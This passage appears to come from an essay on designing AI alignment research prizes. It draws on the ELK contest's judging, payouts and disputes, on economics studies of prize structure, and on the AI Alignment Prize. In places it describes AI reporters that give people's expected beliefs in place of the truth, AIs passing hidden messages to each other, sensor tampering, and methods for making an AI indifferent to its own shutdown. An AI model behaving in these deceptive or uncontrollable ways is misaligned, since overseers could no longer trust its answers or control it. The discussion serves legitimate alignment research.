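If the reporter can choose which activations to read for each question, the penalty sometimes favors a false answer. Suppose in one case it takes 40 activations to work out what a person will believe, but 60 to work out what happened. The false answer then gets the smaller penalty. The center's original report had described almost the same failure in a method that penalized reporters for using results from late in the predictor's computation, since the predictor may sometimes compute what people will believe before it computes the truth.

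One counterexample concerns the order in which the predictor works things out, and the other concerns how many activations the reporter has to read. The judges wrote that the two were technically different but had an identical structure, which made it "a little bit ambiguous" whether such proposals should get a prize. A judge would call the second one new when comparing the assumptions word for word, but not when comparing the arguments.

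The judges mostly avoided deciding whether an old argument applied to a new quantity counts as new, because most of these proposals had other ingredients that required a more complicated counterexample. For instance, some entrants made the reporter read the same fixed set of activations every time. To break that version, the judges imagined a predictor that stores facts in unpredictable places, so that no fixed set would contain what an honest reporter needs. They did not explain how they treated proposals without such an ingredient. A funder could settle the question before the contest.

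### What the judges admitted

The judges said they had made many fuzzy judgement calls and no doubt plenty of mistakes. They apologized but did not plan to correct the mistakes, for lack of time. They also warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value, since many interesting ideas did not qualify.

After the first round, one entrant who hadn't won commented on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that the time spent on apparent blind alleys "may or may not say something about my fitness for the field". Losing was little evidence either way, because judges applying the worst-case standard rejected promising proposals as well as confused ones.

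Organizers can more easily defend a refusal to correct mistakes when they admit that some exist. If just the 24 people with honorable mentions had appealed, the judges would have had to reconsider 24 technical arguments, most of them about the same $4,000 difference. But a small panel that won't revise its decisions should at least check that it has read the right document before it sends out the results.

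### An entrant disputes an honorable mention

One entrant won a prize for one proposal and an honorable mention for another, the fifth they had submitted. In the comments under the results, they argued that no known counterexample applied to the fifth proposal.

The proposal reversed the usual direction of training. Instead of producing an answer from the predictor's state, a model would learn to generate the state from a question and its answer. Given the question "What is on the pedestal?" and the answer "A diamond", it would generate activations that represent a diamond on the pedestal. To answer a new question, the system would compare how well each possible answer explains the state it has observed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer is proportional to how likely it was beforehand multiplied by the probability that the model would generate the observed state from it:

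P(answer | question, state) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(state | question, answer)

The entrant thought that a penalty on computation would favor honesty here. A direct generator goes straight from "diamond" to a diamond, while a generator based on human beliefs needs extra computation to find every situation in which a person would answer "diamond", including those with a screen in front of the camera.

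The entrant first assumed that the judges had rejected the proposal because of the random-answer counterexample. A judge replied that they had grouped it with the proposals for helping another AI, which fail because of hidden messages. The entrant objected that hidden messages would make this model perform worse, because its training rewards it for matching the true distribution of states and a secret code would move it away from that distribution.

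The judge then admitted misremembering the proposal and raised a new objection, assuming that the model would generate the activations one at a time. The entrant pointed out that the first page of the submission described a model that generates them all together. At that point the judge realized that they had been looking at the entrant's second submission throughout the discussion and had not noticed that the fifth was very similar.

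After finding the right version, the judge agreed that it seemed more promising than the proposals that hidden messages could defeat, but suggested another way it might fail. The generator might fill in the activations in order while treating the person's answer as correct, and so give tampering a very low probability. If it still generated evidence of tampering early on, it might then treat the answer as a mistake and no longer treat the diamond as present. The judge thought this counterexample would probably work but had not yet described it formally. The entrant posted a rebuttal and later withdrew it.

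The proposal may well fail, but not for the reason that put it in the lower tier. The judge compared the new objection to the existing one about results from late in the predictor's computation, and said this proposal seemed somewhat harder to break. That puts it close to the ambiguous case, where a prize of at least $5,000 was possible, but the judge did not offer to change the award.

Arguing with the judges was a normal part of the contest. One person who received an award when the contest opened thanked the Alignment Research Center in a comment and tried to rebut one of its published counterexamples in the same comment. The later dispute was more awkward because it came after the center had decided the awards. Before announcing the results, the judges could have sent each entrant near a cutoff one sentence naming the counterexample that defeated the proposal and asked for a short reply.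 The entrant in that dispute would probably have noticed the mix-up at once.

### A tier that nobody had announced

Honorable mentions were not in the contest rules. The center had given $1,000 to one of the four earlier proposals at the launch, so there was some precedent for the amount, but entrants had no reason to expect it if their proposals did not qualify for $5,000.

Without the unannounced $1,000 tier, the judges would have had to choose between $5,000 and nothing for each honorable mention. Entrants who would otherwise have received nothing were better off with the $1,000, but the judges might have awarded $5,000 in some of the doubtful cases. Raising all 24 honorable mentions to the minimum prize would have cost another $96,000, while paying nothing for them would have saved $24,000.

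## Choosing the amounts: what tiers do to entrants' effort

A prize can affect how hard people work only if they know about it beforehand. The 24 honorable mentions in the ELK contest came as a surprise, so they can't have encouraged anyone to enter. The announced prizes of $5,000 and $50,000 could have, and the chances of winning each one affected which kind of entry was worth attempting.

### A safe entry and an ambitious one

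Suppose an entrant must choose between two projects. The safe project repairs a familiar kind of proposal. It takes 25 hours and has a 16% chance of winning $5,000. The ambitious project is a new kind of training method. It takes 100 hours and has a 0.5% chance of winning $50,000 and a 10% chance of winning $5,000. The 16% is about the share of ELK proposals that won a prize. Apart from that figure and the prize amounts, these numbers are invented.

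| | Safe | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 25 | 100 |
| Expected money from the $5,000 tier | $800 | $500 |
| Expected money from the $50,000 tier | $0 | $250 |
| Total | $800 | $750 |
| Per hour | $32 | $7.50 |

An entrant who cares only about money should choose the safe project. For the ambitious one to pay $32 an hour, its 100 hours would have to bring in $3,200 on average. The $5,000 tier supplies $500 of this, so the top prize has to supply the other $2,700. At a 0.5% chance of winning, the top prize would have to be $2,700 ÷ 0.005, or $540,000.

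This figure depends heavily on the 0.5% chance, which nobody can estimate well for an unsolved problem. If the chance is 1%, a top prize of $270,000 is enough, but if it is 0.1%, the funder needs $2.7 million.

The funder could instead pay more for ambitious entries that fall short. If the top prize stays at $50,000, the 10% chance of a smaller award has to be worth $2,950 on average, so that award must be $29,500. Both plans cost the funder an average of $3,200 per ambitious entry, but the risks are quite different. With 20 ambitious entries, there is about a 90% chance that nobody wins the top prize, so the $540,000 prize will usually cost nothing and occasionally cost more than half a million dollars. The $29,500 tier will cost about $59,000 in a typical contest. However, judges must be able to tell a worthwhile ambitious failure from an ordinary one, or everybody will describe their entry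 as ambitious.

An entrant with 100 hours could also make four safe attempts. If the funder paid for each separately, the entrant would earn $3,200 on average. The Alignment Research Center promised only what a person's best proposal deserved. Assuming the attempts are independent, the entrant has about a 50% chance of at least one success, and so expects about $2,500 under that rule, or $25 an hour. The rule reduces the advantage of safe entries but doesn't come close to removing it.

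The example leaves out curiosity, reputation and job prospects. These would have to make the ambitious project worth an extra $2,450 to the entrant for its hourly return to match the safe one's. That is quite possible, since a research job is worth far more. However, a safe entry may impress an employer nearly as much in a quarter of the time. Many people also have 25 spare hours but not 100, whatever the hourly return. The imbalance matters most to a funder who wants new ideas, since one who mainly wants to find talented people might be content with safe entries.

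### One prize or several

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how a competition should divide £100 between a first and a second prize. He suggested a ratio of 3 to 1 but never said what the organizer was trying to achieve. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2000) answers his question for an organizer who wants to maximize entrants' total effort.

In their model, every contestant chooses how much effort to put in and bears the cost whether or not they win a prize. Whoever puts in the most effort wins the first prize, the next wins the second, and so on. Contestants know their own ability but not anyone else's, and they care about their average winnings, not about risk. An effort of *x* costs a contestant *c* × *γ*(*x*), where *c* is lower for abler people and the function *γ* is the same for everyone.

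If each additional unit of effort is no harder than the last, the organizer does best to put all the money into the first prize. If each unit is harder than the last, several prizes may be better. Moldovanu and Sela illustrate the second case with the economist Avinash Dixit, who reportedly offered $20 to the student who clapped longest at the end of his course. They joke that their own tests found that the pain of clapping rises steeply, so they recommend several prizes.

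A second prize makes missing the first less of a loss, so the ablest contestants put in less effort. People of middling and low ability put in more, because they have a more realistic chance of winning the second prize than the first. If each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, the ablest contestants cut back less than they would if every unit were equally hard, and the effort added by the others can exceed the effort lost from the ablest.

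The size of these effects is easier to see in Moldovanu and Sela's example. Three contestants have values of *c* drawn evenly from between 0.5, the most able, and 1. The prizes *V*₁ and *V*₂ add up to 1. With steady costs, a contestant's effort is *A*(*c*)*V*₁ + *B*(*c*)*V*₂, where

*A*(*c*) = 8*c* − 8 − 8 ln *c*

*B*(*c*) = 16 − 16*c* + 12 ln *c*

If the cost rises with the square of effort, the contestant's effort is the square root of that sum, and the best split is roughly 63% for the first prize and 37% for the second. The formulas give these efforts:

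| Contestant | Steady costs, one prize | Steady costs, 63/37 | Rising costs, one prize | Rising costs, 63/37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most able (*c* = 0.5) | 1.55 | 0.86 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Middling (*c* = 0.75) | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Weak (*c* = 0.9) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Average over all abilities | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Even when each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, the best split raises average effort by only about 4%, and it reduces the most able contestant's effort by a quarter. A funder who needs one excellent entry might reasonably prefer a single prize here, although two prizes do better by Moldovanu and Sela's criterion. If the goal is to have many people engage with a problem, the funder should prefer the split.

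Contestants' dislike of risk is another reason to offer more prizes. Moldovanu and Sela conjectured that several prizes would be best if contestants were risk-averse enough. In *Performance-Maximizing Contests*, Olszewski and Siegel (2017) studied contests with many contestants and concluded that in the typical risk-averse case the organizer should award many prizes that decline gradually in value. *Effort-Maximizing Contests* even describes conditions under which nearly every contestant should get something. One condition is that the first bit of effort is almost no burden, which wasn't true of ELK because entrants had to read a long technical report before they could begin.

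The reading acted rather like an entry fee. In Moldovanu and Sela's rising-cost example, a second prize was still worth offering when the organizer could charge a fee, even though a fee keeps out many of the people whom a second prize encourages. With a single prize, the best fee was zero, and the organizer did better still with two prizes and no fee.

These results apply only loosely to ELK. In the model, whoever works hardest wins, but someone can spend 100 hours on a conceptual problem and produce nothing. ELK entrants also had to meet a condition rather than beat each other, so one person's $5,000 didn't reduce what anyone else could win. A funder can therefore learn little about the effect of a $5,000 tier from how a second prize affects rivals.

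Competition for a fixed fund does have one advantage for a conceptual prize, which is that it restrains lenient judges. *Optimal contests* (2024) mentions a model by Letina, Liu and Netzer in which a contest gives a lenient reviewer a reason to punish people who don't try. A judge can't give one entrant more from a fixed fund without giving another less, whereas a judge who can award $5,000 to any qualifying proposal is limited only by the budget.

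Terwiesch and Xu's 2008 model of innovation contests is closer to the situation of a funder who wants new ideas, because its organizer values good solutions rather than effort itself. They accept the standard finding that each person works less hard when there are more competitors, but a larger group also produces more varied solutions, which can outweigh the lost effort. They also found that people underinvest less when the award depends on the solution's quality, which supports having tiers. This is difficult to apply to a conceptual prize because the organizer has to recognize a good solution.

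### When nobody knows whether the problem can be solved

Entrants may also give up because they start to doubt that a solution exists. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies contests in which an innovation may be impossible, and the organizer needs only one success and can recognize it. Contestants become more pessimistic as their own attempts fail and as they learn that others have failed.

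Halac and colleagues show that it can be better to keep all results secret until the end and divide the prize equally among everyone who succeeded. The more obvious design gives the whole prize to the first person who succeeds and announces the success at once. Changing only one of that design's two features doesn't help.

Suppose two people compete for $10,000 over two weeks, and there is a 50% chance that a solution exists. If it does, each person has a 50% chance of finding it in a week of work. A week of work costs each person $900 in time. Both work the first week, and one of them, Ana, doesn't find a solution.

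With public results and one winner, Ana continues only if her rival has failed too. Two failures reduce her estimate of the chance that a solution exists from 50% to 20%. If she succeeds, she can expect $7,500, because her rival has a 50% chance of succeeding in the same week, in which case they split the money. Another week of work is worth 20% × 50% × $7,500, or $750. That is less than $900, so she stops, and so does her rival.

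With secret results and equal shares, Ana sees a one-in-six chance that her rival has already succeeded. In that case a solution certainly exists and a success would bring her $5,000, so another week of work is worth $2,500. In the other five cases, the week is worth $750, as before. The average is about $1,040, so she keeps working.

Secrecy alone would fail because there would be no money left for Ana if her rival had already succeeded. Sharing alone would also fail, because Ana would know if both had failed and would stop, and if her rival had succeeded, the organizer would no longer need her work.

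In a less technical account from Columbia Business School, Halac describes a contest that starts with public results and one winner, then keeps results secret and shares the prize equally. The switch should come earlier when success is less likely.

Halac and colleagues pay only people who succeed, so the sharing in their model isn't partial credit. Their argument for secrecy also depends on failures revealing only that the problem may be impossible. In ELK, a failed proposal came with a counterexample that showed other people what to avoid. If the Alignment Research Center had kept every failure secret, entrants might have wasted weeks repeating them. The argument still applies in part, because an organizer who announces during the contest that nobody is close to the top prize may cause some entrants to stop. The organizer should therefore have a reason for announcing it.

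### Experiments on pay and exploration

*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021) reports a field experiment with a large life sciences company. Some participants competed for a single prize, and others for the same total shared among the ten best innovations. The single prize produced significantly more novel work, and the difference was much larger for teams than for individuals. This is evidence against assuming that more prizes make entrants more adventurous. But the company could judge which innovations were best, and the participants were not working on a problem that might have no solution.

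The timing of payment may matter as much as the number of prizes. In *Motivating Innovation*, a 2011 theoretical paper, Manso argued that encouraging someone to try new methods requires tolerating early failure and rewarding long-term success. If pay depends on every period's results, it is often sensible to repeat a method that already works.

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested this in a laboratory experiment. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe and price. One group received a fixed wage, a second received half the profits from every period, and a third received half the profits from the last 10 periods only. The third group could experiment early on without reducing their pay, and still had a strong reason to find a good strategy. They explored more than the other two groups and were more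 likely to discover the best strategy. Ederer and Manso also found that the threat of early termination discouraged exploration.

But people running a lemonade stand see their profits after every attempt, while an alignment researcher with a new training method has no comparable feedback. A one-time contest also can't reward someone later for an approach that has failed so far, though a recurring prize might if people trust it to continue.

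### The AI Alignment Prize, 2017 to 2019

The AI Alignment Prize ran four times. It accepted technical, philosophical and strategic work on AI alignment. The organizers set no specific problem or fixed standard for winning, and chose the best entries. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) had planned to award $5,000 in the first round, but they received over 40 entries, far more than they had hoped, and paid $15,000 to six people. One of the $2,000 prizes was plainly partial credit, since the judges wrote that they were not fans of the overall proposal but found the accompanying philosophical ideas intriguing.

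Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize after the fourth round (*Announcement*). LessWrong gives the total paid as $50,000, but the amounts it lists for the four rounds add up to $60,000.

| Round | Entries | Awards | Paid | Awards per entry | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | 15% | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | 14% | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | 17% | $833 |
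| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | 40% | $2,000 |

Entries fell from around 20 a month in the first round to fewer than two a month in the fourth. The decline in total entries per round was less steep, because the first round lasted about two months and the fourth about five and a half. Over the same rounds, the average prize money per entry rose more than fivefold, so a worse expected payout does not explain the decline.

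The organizers and other readers proposed several explanations in the comments under the final announcement. One organizer thought that novelty had attracted many people to the first two rounds and then worn off. He also thought the prize had too little money and prestige. In his view, nobody would do good alignment work just for a chance at $5,000, but offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. He thought prestige mattered more, and he expected it to decline as the number of entries fell, which would reduce entries further.

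Another commenter instead expected the number of entries to settle at some level above zero, because each entrant has a better chance of winning when there are fewer competitors. The small drop from 12 to 10 roughly fits this, but two rounds are too few to tell. This commenter also argued that nobody had really tried offering more money, and that prizes might work if a productive researcher could expect to make a living from them.

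Several people blamed discouragement. One, who had felt it in the second round, suggested that about 30 people who would not otherwise have attempted alignment research had tried once, seen how polished the winning entries were, and given up. Others said they had lost interest because the winners were mostly people who would have done the work anyway. One reader said that, as far as he could tell, every winner either worked on alignment full time or had the financial support to concentrate on it. He had not entered because he had a job and expected a winning entry to take about a month.

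One of the winners disputed this. He had developed his idea in his spare time, alongside coursework and research on molecule design, thinking about it for perhaps 5 to 10 hours a week. For a follow-up piece, he spent about 5 hours finding the answer, 3 hours formalizing it, and 5 hours making it look nice. Polish took more than a third of that time, which supports the complaint that polished winning entries discourage newcomers.

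These explanations are hard to tell apart, partly because the organizers declined to publish a list of all the entries. They understandably wanted only the winners to get attention, but outsiders therefore can't check whether newcomers disappeared while professionals stayed. Loss of novelty and discouragement would both produce the pattern in the table, and both may have contributed. One commenter suggested a short survey of past entrants, which might have distinguished between them.

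The right amounts depend on which explanation is correct. If money was the problem, the first prize should be larger, but if entrants were discouraged, a larger first prize might make things worse by attracting more professionals. The reader with the job proposed smaller payments for good efforts that did not succeed. Another person concluded from the discussion that a competition was the wrong format because beginners need gradual rewards, "not one-shot high stakes", and suggested a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring.

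One commenter proposed two separate prizes. A conventional prize would bring prestige to the field. The other would run continuously, pay as soon as an entry met a certain standard, and deduct any salary or grants the author had already received for the work. The deduction would direct money to people who need it, but the organizers would have to ask every entrant about their income, and researchers might object to earning less than an amateur for the same idea.

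Another commenter defended paying established researchers at first, even for work they would have done anyway. The commenter argued that the money affects people who see steady rewards and then spend months preparing to compete, so the organizers should commit to several rounds in advance. The prize ended after little more than a year, which was probably too short to test this. The organizer who suggested ending it explained that it isn't fun to run a project that doesn't grow.

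The prize did prompt some work. Scott Garrabrant, who won the $5,000 first prize in the first round, said his winning post had been about 20% written for months and that he probably would not have finished it without the prize. Writing it also led him to publish more. One researcher said that without the prize she would have written an essay on her research agenda much later or not at all.

People were often motivated by something other than money. In a comment on the announcement by Mowshowitz and colleagues, an amateur wrote that the prize had spurred them to put in some effort, and that they were confident it was "not about the money". They thought the prize had shown them that serious researchers wanted ideas from people like them. Another reader found thoughtful comments almost more rewarding than a payment.

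ELK paid about $1,400 per proposal on average, less than the $2,000 in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, but attracted almost 20 times as many proposals. ELK had larger individual prizes, a defined problem and a promise of feedback, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

### The hours ELK entrants reported

Holden Karnofsky estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on ELK, including reading the report. The Alignment Research Center would have paid him $15,000 had he been eligible, which works out to $500 to $750 an hour. Some of that time felt like leisure because he could think about the problem on walks. Halfway through, he wasn't sure he was on track for a prize, but he already felt he understood why the problem was hard, which was the main benefit he had wanted.

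Ajeya Cotra, who helped write the ELK report but did not work at the center, predicted that if she had started with the finished report, she would have needed about 10 hours to read it and ask questions and another 10 to develop a proposal, and would have had about a 50% chance of winning $5,000. That works out to $125 an hour, not counting larger prizes. At the 16% success rate of actual proposals, the same 20 hours would have earned $40 an hour.

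Both of them knew the center's researchers well, and Karnofsky warned that his background made him hard to compare with other people. An employee of the center gave a rough standard for outsiders. Someone with a technical degree but no alignment experience was a fairly good fit for the field if they could produce a decent proposal in about 30 hours. Someone who had already thought a lot about alignment should need 2 to 8 hours.

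A successful proposal would therefore earn the newcomer about $170 an hour and the experienced researcher at least $600. Newcomers presumably also win less often. A funder can estimate the prize needed to make entry worthwhile by multiplying the hours by an hourly rate and dividing by the chance of winning. At $50 an hour, a newcomer who needs 30 hours and has a 20% chance of winning requires a prize of $7,500, while an experienced researcher who needs 5 hours and has a 50% chance requires $500. No single amount suits both, so a funder should decide which group it wants to attract.

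Several people mentioned obstacles that a larger prize would not remove. A machine learning engineer with about seven years of experience thought of two strategies within two hours of reading but hesitated to submit them for fear of wasting the center's time. Others replied that the center would want to see the ideas. But one person who had been on the forum for about a month when they received an award at the contest's opening said it made them want to try harder and that "your incentive is working".

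The deadline also affected effort. The center at first said it might end the contest early if it received more entries than expected. One reader replied that this made them significantly more hesitant to start, because they had planned to spread the work over several weeks and feared the contest would close before they finished.

The risk that a contest will close early discourages long projects most. Suppose the contest has a 10% chance of closing each week. A safe entry that takes one week keeps 90% of its expected value, or $720. An ambitious entry that takes four weeks keeps about 66%, so its expected value falls from $750 to about $490, or less than $5 an hour. The Alignment Research Center later set a submission deadline of February 15. A funder worried about too many entries could set a deadline from the start and cap the total payout, which would protect the budget without penalizing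 the people who take longest.

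## Avoiding payment for known ideas in new words

Most of the 197 ELK proposals explored approaches that the Alignment Research Center had already considered. Its rules allowed it to pay for such ideas, and it paid for many. Whether that wastes money depends partly on how the entrant got the idea, which a judge often can't tell from the text.

### Four entrants with the same idea

Suppose the judges of an ELK contest already have notes on the idea of training many reporters separately and trusting an answer only if all the reporters agree on it. Four people then submit the same idea.

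Ben has never come across the idea and works it out from the description of the problem. Chloe has read about it on a forum and proposes it as an "epistemic quorum of plural narrators". Omar also starts from the forum version, but he specifies how the reporters' training should differ and what the system does when they disagree. While writing this, he notices that if the human simulator is easier to learn than the direct translator, nearly all the reporters will be human simulators and agree on false answers. Eli copies an entry that Ben has posted online and rearranges the paragraphs.

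| Case | What a funder who wants ideas gains | What a funder who wants researchers gains |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery (Ben) | Slight evidence that the idea is an obvious one to try | Good evidence that Ben can do this work |
| Restatement (Chloe) | Nothing, unless her wording makes the idea easier to understand | Evidence that she reads the literature |
| Known idea made more precise (Omar) | A version that researchers can examine, and a reason to drop it | Good evidence that Omar can do this work |
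| Copy (Eli) | Nothing | Nothing, and Ben may stop posting his ideas |

A judge can tell Chloe's entry from Omar's by translating both back into the older vocabulary. Once the judge replaces "quorum" with "agreement" and "narrators" with "reporters", Chloe's entry contains nothing that wasn't in the judges' notes, while Omar's still contains a training procedure and a counterexample. The Alignment Research Center did receive proposals to make reporters agree, and objected to them much as Omar does.

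Ben's case is harder because his entry could have the same content as Chloe's or Eli's. The judge needs evidence from outside the entry, such as dated drafts or a conversation in which the judge changes a detail of the problem and asks what happens to the idea. A funder who wants only ideas can skip this and pay Omar alone.

### How far the ELK proposals converged

The Alignment Research Center was surprised by the number and quality of the submissions, and it said it had underestimated how much they would converge. It sorted about 90% of them, or about 177, into nine main strategies and seven smaller groups of proposals, an average of about 11 submissions each.

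Several of these groups repeated ideas that the center had already discussed in public. Many entrants suggested that AI assistants could help people label the training data, or that AI systems could debate each other to expose misleading answers. The original ELK report had covered these proposals. Its human simulator was already meant to imitate people with a great deal of AI help, including from systems that other AI systems helped to train.

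Other entrants proposed better sensors. In the comments under the Alignment Research Center's announcement, one person suggested checking how the diamond reflects light, another proposed a chip inside the diamond that would send signed, timestamped messages, and a third designed a transparent box with sensors and a battery inside. The center had discussed sensors in an earlier post and was mainly interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering.

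When the center announced the contest, it believed it had explored only a small fraction of the possible training methods. If the 197 proposals mostly stay within that fraction, there may be fewer promising methods than it thought. But the entrants had also all read the same report, with its diamond, two reporters and failed fixes, which may have led them to the same next step. Someone who had never read the report might have tried something else, but would also have been less likely to qualify for a prize.

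Proposals in the same family can also differ in ways that matter. One group of entrants proposed training on judgements from a series of increasingly careful human overseers, hoping the reporter would continue the series until it reached the truth. The Alignment Research Center noted that this resembled an existing proposal. It objected that the reporter might learn to imitate an overseer slightly more careful than any in the training data, who could still miss some tampering.

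A more precise version labels every judgement with the overseer's position in the series. An imitation of the 12th overseer then does badly on data from the 3rd, because it doesn't copy the 3rd overseer's mistakes. The original objection no longer applies, so the center needed a new one, which is that if the training data stop at the 10th overseer, a reporter asked for the 1,000th may treat that number as a data-entry error and answer accordingly. A judge who stops reading after seeing "better overseers" in the title would miss the difference. This risk is real, because the center's own judge confused two similar submissions by the same person in the dispute over an honorable mention.

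### Was the center right to pay for them?

The Alignment Research Center paid for ideas it had already considered because it wanted to prepare people to contribute. An entrant who independently reaches an idea the judges already had shows that they understand the problem.

Acting on this reason was expensive. Sixteen of the 29 winning entries belonged to one family, in which the reporter earns a reward for helping another AI. Two of the 29 were by Holden Karnofsky, who couldn't accept money. Even if both of his were in this family, the center spent at least $70,000 on it, at $5,000 per prize. The center did not need 16 entries to learn that a reporter's answers should be useful, though some of them may have contained new tricks, and it did find several new tricks across the contest.

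Paying only for new ideas would have saved less than it seems, because the funder would have had to raise the prize to keep entrants' expected winnings the same. Suppose an entrant has a 20% chance of meeting the bar, and the judges already know four out of five qualifying ideas. If the funder pays $5,000 for any qualifying idea, the entrant's expected winnings are $1,000. If it pays only for new ones, they fall to $200, and the funder has to raise the prize to $25,000 to bring them back to $1,000. With 50 qualifying entries, of which 10 are new, the funder pays $250,000 under either rule.

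This calculation assumes that entrants can't tell which ideas are new. Established researchers often can, since they talk to each other and know what the judges have tried. A rule that pays only for novelty therefore favors them over newcomers, which is the opposite of what the center wanted. A funder who mainly wants new ideas might be happy with that.

The center's rules also allowed more than $5,000 for a known idea that it found promising, but its reason supports the $5,000 prize better than the larger ones. Qualifying for $5,000 already shows that the entrant understands the problem, and paying more doesn't get the center an idea it lacked. If the idea was hard to reach, it may still be some evidence of talent. A funder could reasonably pay a flat amount for rediscovery and reserve larger prizes for entries that add something.

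### Publishing what the judges know

The simplest way to avoid paying for known ideas is to publish them before the contest opens. The ELK report did this unusually well because it explained each failed method together with the counterexample that broke it, so an entrant who copied one would immediately fail the bar. The center also added the relevant counterexamples to its list for the four proposals it rewarded at launch. Entrants could still be paid for repeating an idea the center knew only if the center had not published it with a counterexample.

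Publishing the known ideas works only if people read them. One commenter on the Alignment Research Center's announcement had seen 66 comments there, returned to find more than a hundred, and decided to post without checking them all, hoping not to repeat anyone. The commenter was also not very far into the ELK report. Each addition to the known ideas gives entrants more to read, which makes entering harder, especially for the people with the least time.

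A published list of known ideas also gives entrants material to restate. If the list doesn't explain why the ideas fail, an entrant like Chloe can find everything she needs to reword one and submit it. The list may also narrow what people try, as the ELK report perhaps did.

Some judges may not want to publish their best ideas, or may not have time to write them up. They could instead write short, dated notes and give them to someone outside the panel to hold until the contest ends. The notes would not help entrants avoid known ideas, but they would keep a judge who has read an entry from sincerely misremembering that they thought of it first. The notes need to be specific, because one that says only "use consistency" could cover many different entries.

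### Adding counterexamples while the contest is running

During the contest, the Alignment Research Center could post new counterexamples for later entries to address. This rule was meant for cases where several submissions shared an idea. The center could then describe the idea in a comment, with credit, and give the counterexample.

Posting counterexamples and refusing to pay for later entries that they defeat limits how often the funder pays for one idea, and lets other entrants know to stop working on it. But whether an entry can win then depends on when it arrives. Suppose one entrant submits a method on January 10, the center posts a counterexample on February 1, and a second entrant submits the same method on February 10, before the deadline. The first can win $5,000 and the second can't win anything, even if the second started earlier and explained the method better. Entrants who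 expect this will submit their ideas before they have thought them through.

The organizers could protect people who are already working on an entry. The center invited entrants to email outlines, and it could have judged anyone who sent one against the list of counterexamples in force on that date. People might then send vague outlines to reserve a place, so each outline would have to be specific enough to show that the final entry contains the same idea. The funder would also have to pay for more duplicates, which it was trying to avoid.

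Keeping ideas secret until the deadline treats early and late entrants alike. After the first round of ELK, the Alignment Research Center named the winners but planned to release summaries of their proposals only after submissions closed. This kept later entrants from copying the winning ideas, but it also kept them from learning that someone had already won money for the method they were working on.

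The same conflict affects entrants' own posts. One person asked whether publishing a blog post on the day they submitted would make them ineligible, noting that it would let discussion begin sooner. The Alignment Research Center's rules let entrants publish a proposal after the contest, or once the center had posted a counterexample to it. That protects entrants from people like Eli but delays discussion by several weeks. The delay is probably worth it when the deadline is only a month or two away.

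### Paying once for each idea, and dividing the money

A funder could instead pay once for each idea, however many people submit it. If the 16 winning entries in the largest ELK family had shared a single $20,000 prize, each would have received $1,250. Giving the whole amount to the first or best entry would have left the other 15 with nothing.

The judges would also have to decide whether similar proposals count as one idea or several. In that family, the judges put the simple versions and the repaired ones in different tiers. Counting both as one idea would make the people who did the repairs share their prize with people who didn't, but counting them as two would give every entrant a reason to present a small change as a separate idea. Paying once works better when entrants choose to combine their efforts, as Jacob Hilton and Holly Mandel did in a joint proposal that won $5,000.

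Dividing the money by each person's contribution is more precise. David Dalrymple, an ELK winner, tried this by using the Shapley value to calculate that 25% of his $5,000 award should go to Scott Viteri, whose comment had helped him.

The result depends heavily on his estimate that he would have been half as likely to have the idea without the comment. Let *p* be the chance, compared with what actually happened, that Dalrymple would have had the idea without the comment. Viteri adds 1 − *p* if he arrives second and nothing if he arrives first, so his average share is

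(1 − *p*) / 2

With *p* at 0.5, this gives the 25%. With *p* at 0.9 it gives 5%, or $250, and with *p* at 0.1, 45%, or $2,250. Only Dalrymple could estimate *p*, and a higher estimate would have left him with more of the money. His generosity is admirable, but a contest can't rely on it, and someone who had copied the idea would not mention the comment.

The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. Suppose the idea would have been impossible without the ELK report, and count its authors as a third contributor. The three can then be ordered in six ways. Viteri adds value only in the two orders where he comes last, and there he adds half, so his share falls to one-sixth, about $830. Dalrymple and the report's authors each get five-twelfths, about $2,080. This division is as logical as the first, though nobody would expect the center to pay itself for writing the report.

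Still, the request was useful and cost the funder nothing extra. Dalrymple believed that the Alignment Research Center had divided the award as he asked, which would mean that it paid Viteri for helping someone else in public. Viteri later won $10,000 for his own proposal. A funder can encourage people to help each other in public by asking every winner, before paying, whether anyone else should share the award, but it shouldn't try to calculate the shares itself.

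### When the judges don't know the literature

Judges can recognize a known idea only if they know it. Koen Holtman, a researcher who had published on corrigibility, thought the whole community around the AI Alignment Awards had this problem. In the comments under the awards' announcement, he argued that the technical side of corrigibility was mostly solved, and that the main open problem was getting companies to use the solutions. In his view, papers with mathematical proofs went unread while people argued over proposals stated in ordinary language.

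The organizers had written that they knew of only a handful of serious attempts at the contest's two problems. When they asked for links, he listed about ten papers, several of them his own. Some develop "indifference" methods, which aim to give an AI system no reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Others describe systems that stop and ask a supervisor when unsure, or that learn what people want and so have a reason to let people switch them off.

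Other commenters disputed the claim that these papers solved corrigibility. One thought the real difficulty was controlling systems that search for ways to achieve a goal, and expected Holtman's methods to work only for systems that can't do anything very impressive. Another, who had read less than half of one paper, took it to be a mathematical solution to a toy problem. This commenter thought the solution would be a significant achievement if correct, but that the hard part was getting a trained system to match the mathematics. Holtman replied that without an actual system of that kind, both optimists and pessimists were speculating.

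A prize panel could avoid most of the argument over whether indifference methods solve corrigibility, because that is a separate question from whether they are new. Such methods had already been proposed before 2023. A judge who had never read the earlier papers might pay for a later one as an original idea. A judge who had read them but thought they addressed the wrong problem might reject a real improvement on them.

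The discussion showed how easily people misremember a literature. The commenter who had read part of Holtman's paper believed that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had proved corrigibility impossible. Holtman answered that they had shown only that one approach failed. Nate Soares, that work's first author, was one of the contest's judges, so the panel knew the work well. But Holtman was concerned that Soares and another judge, John Wentworth, both thought alignment needs a scientific revolution, and he wondered what would happen to less radical entries.

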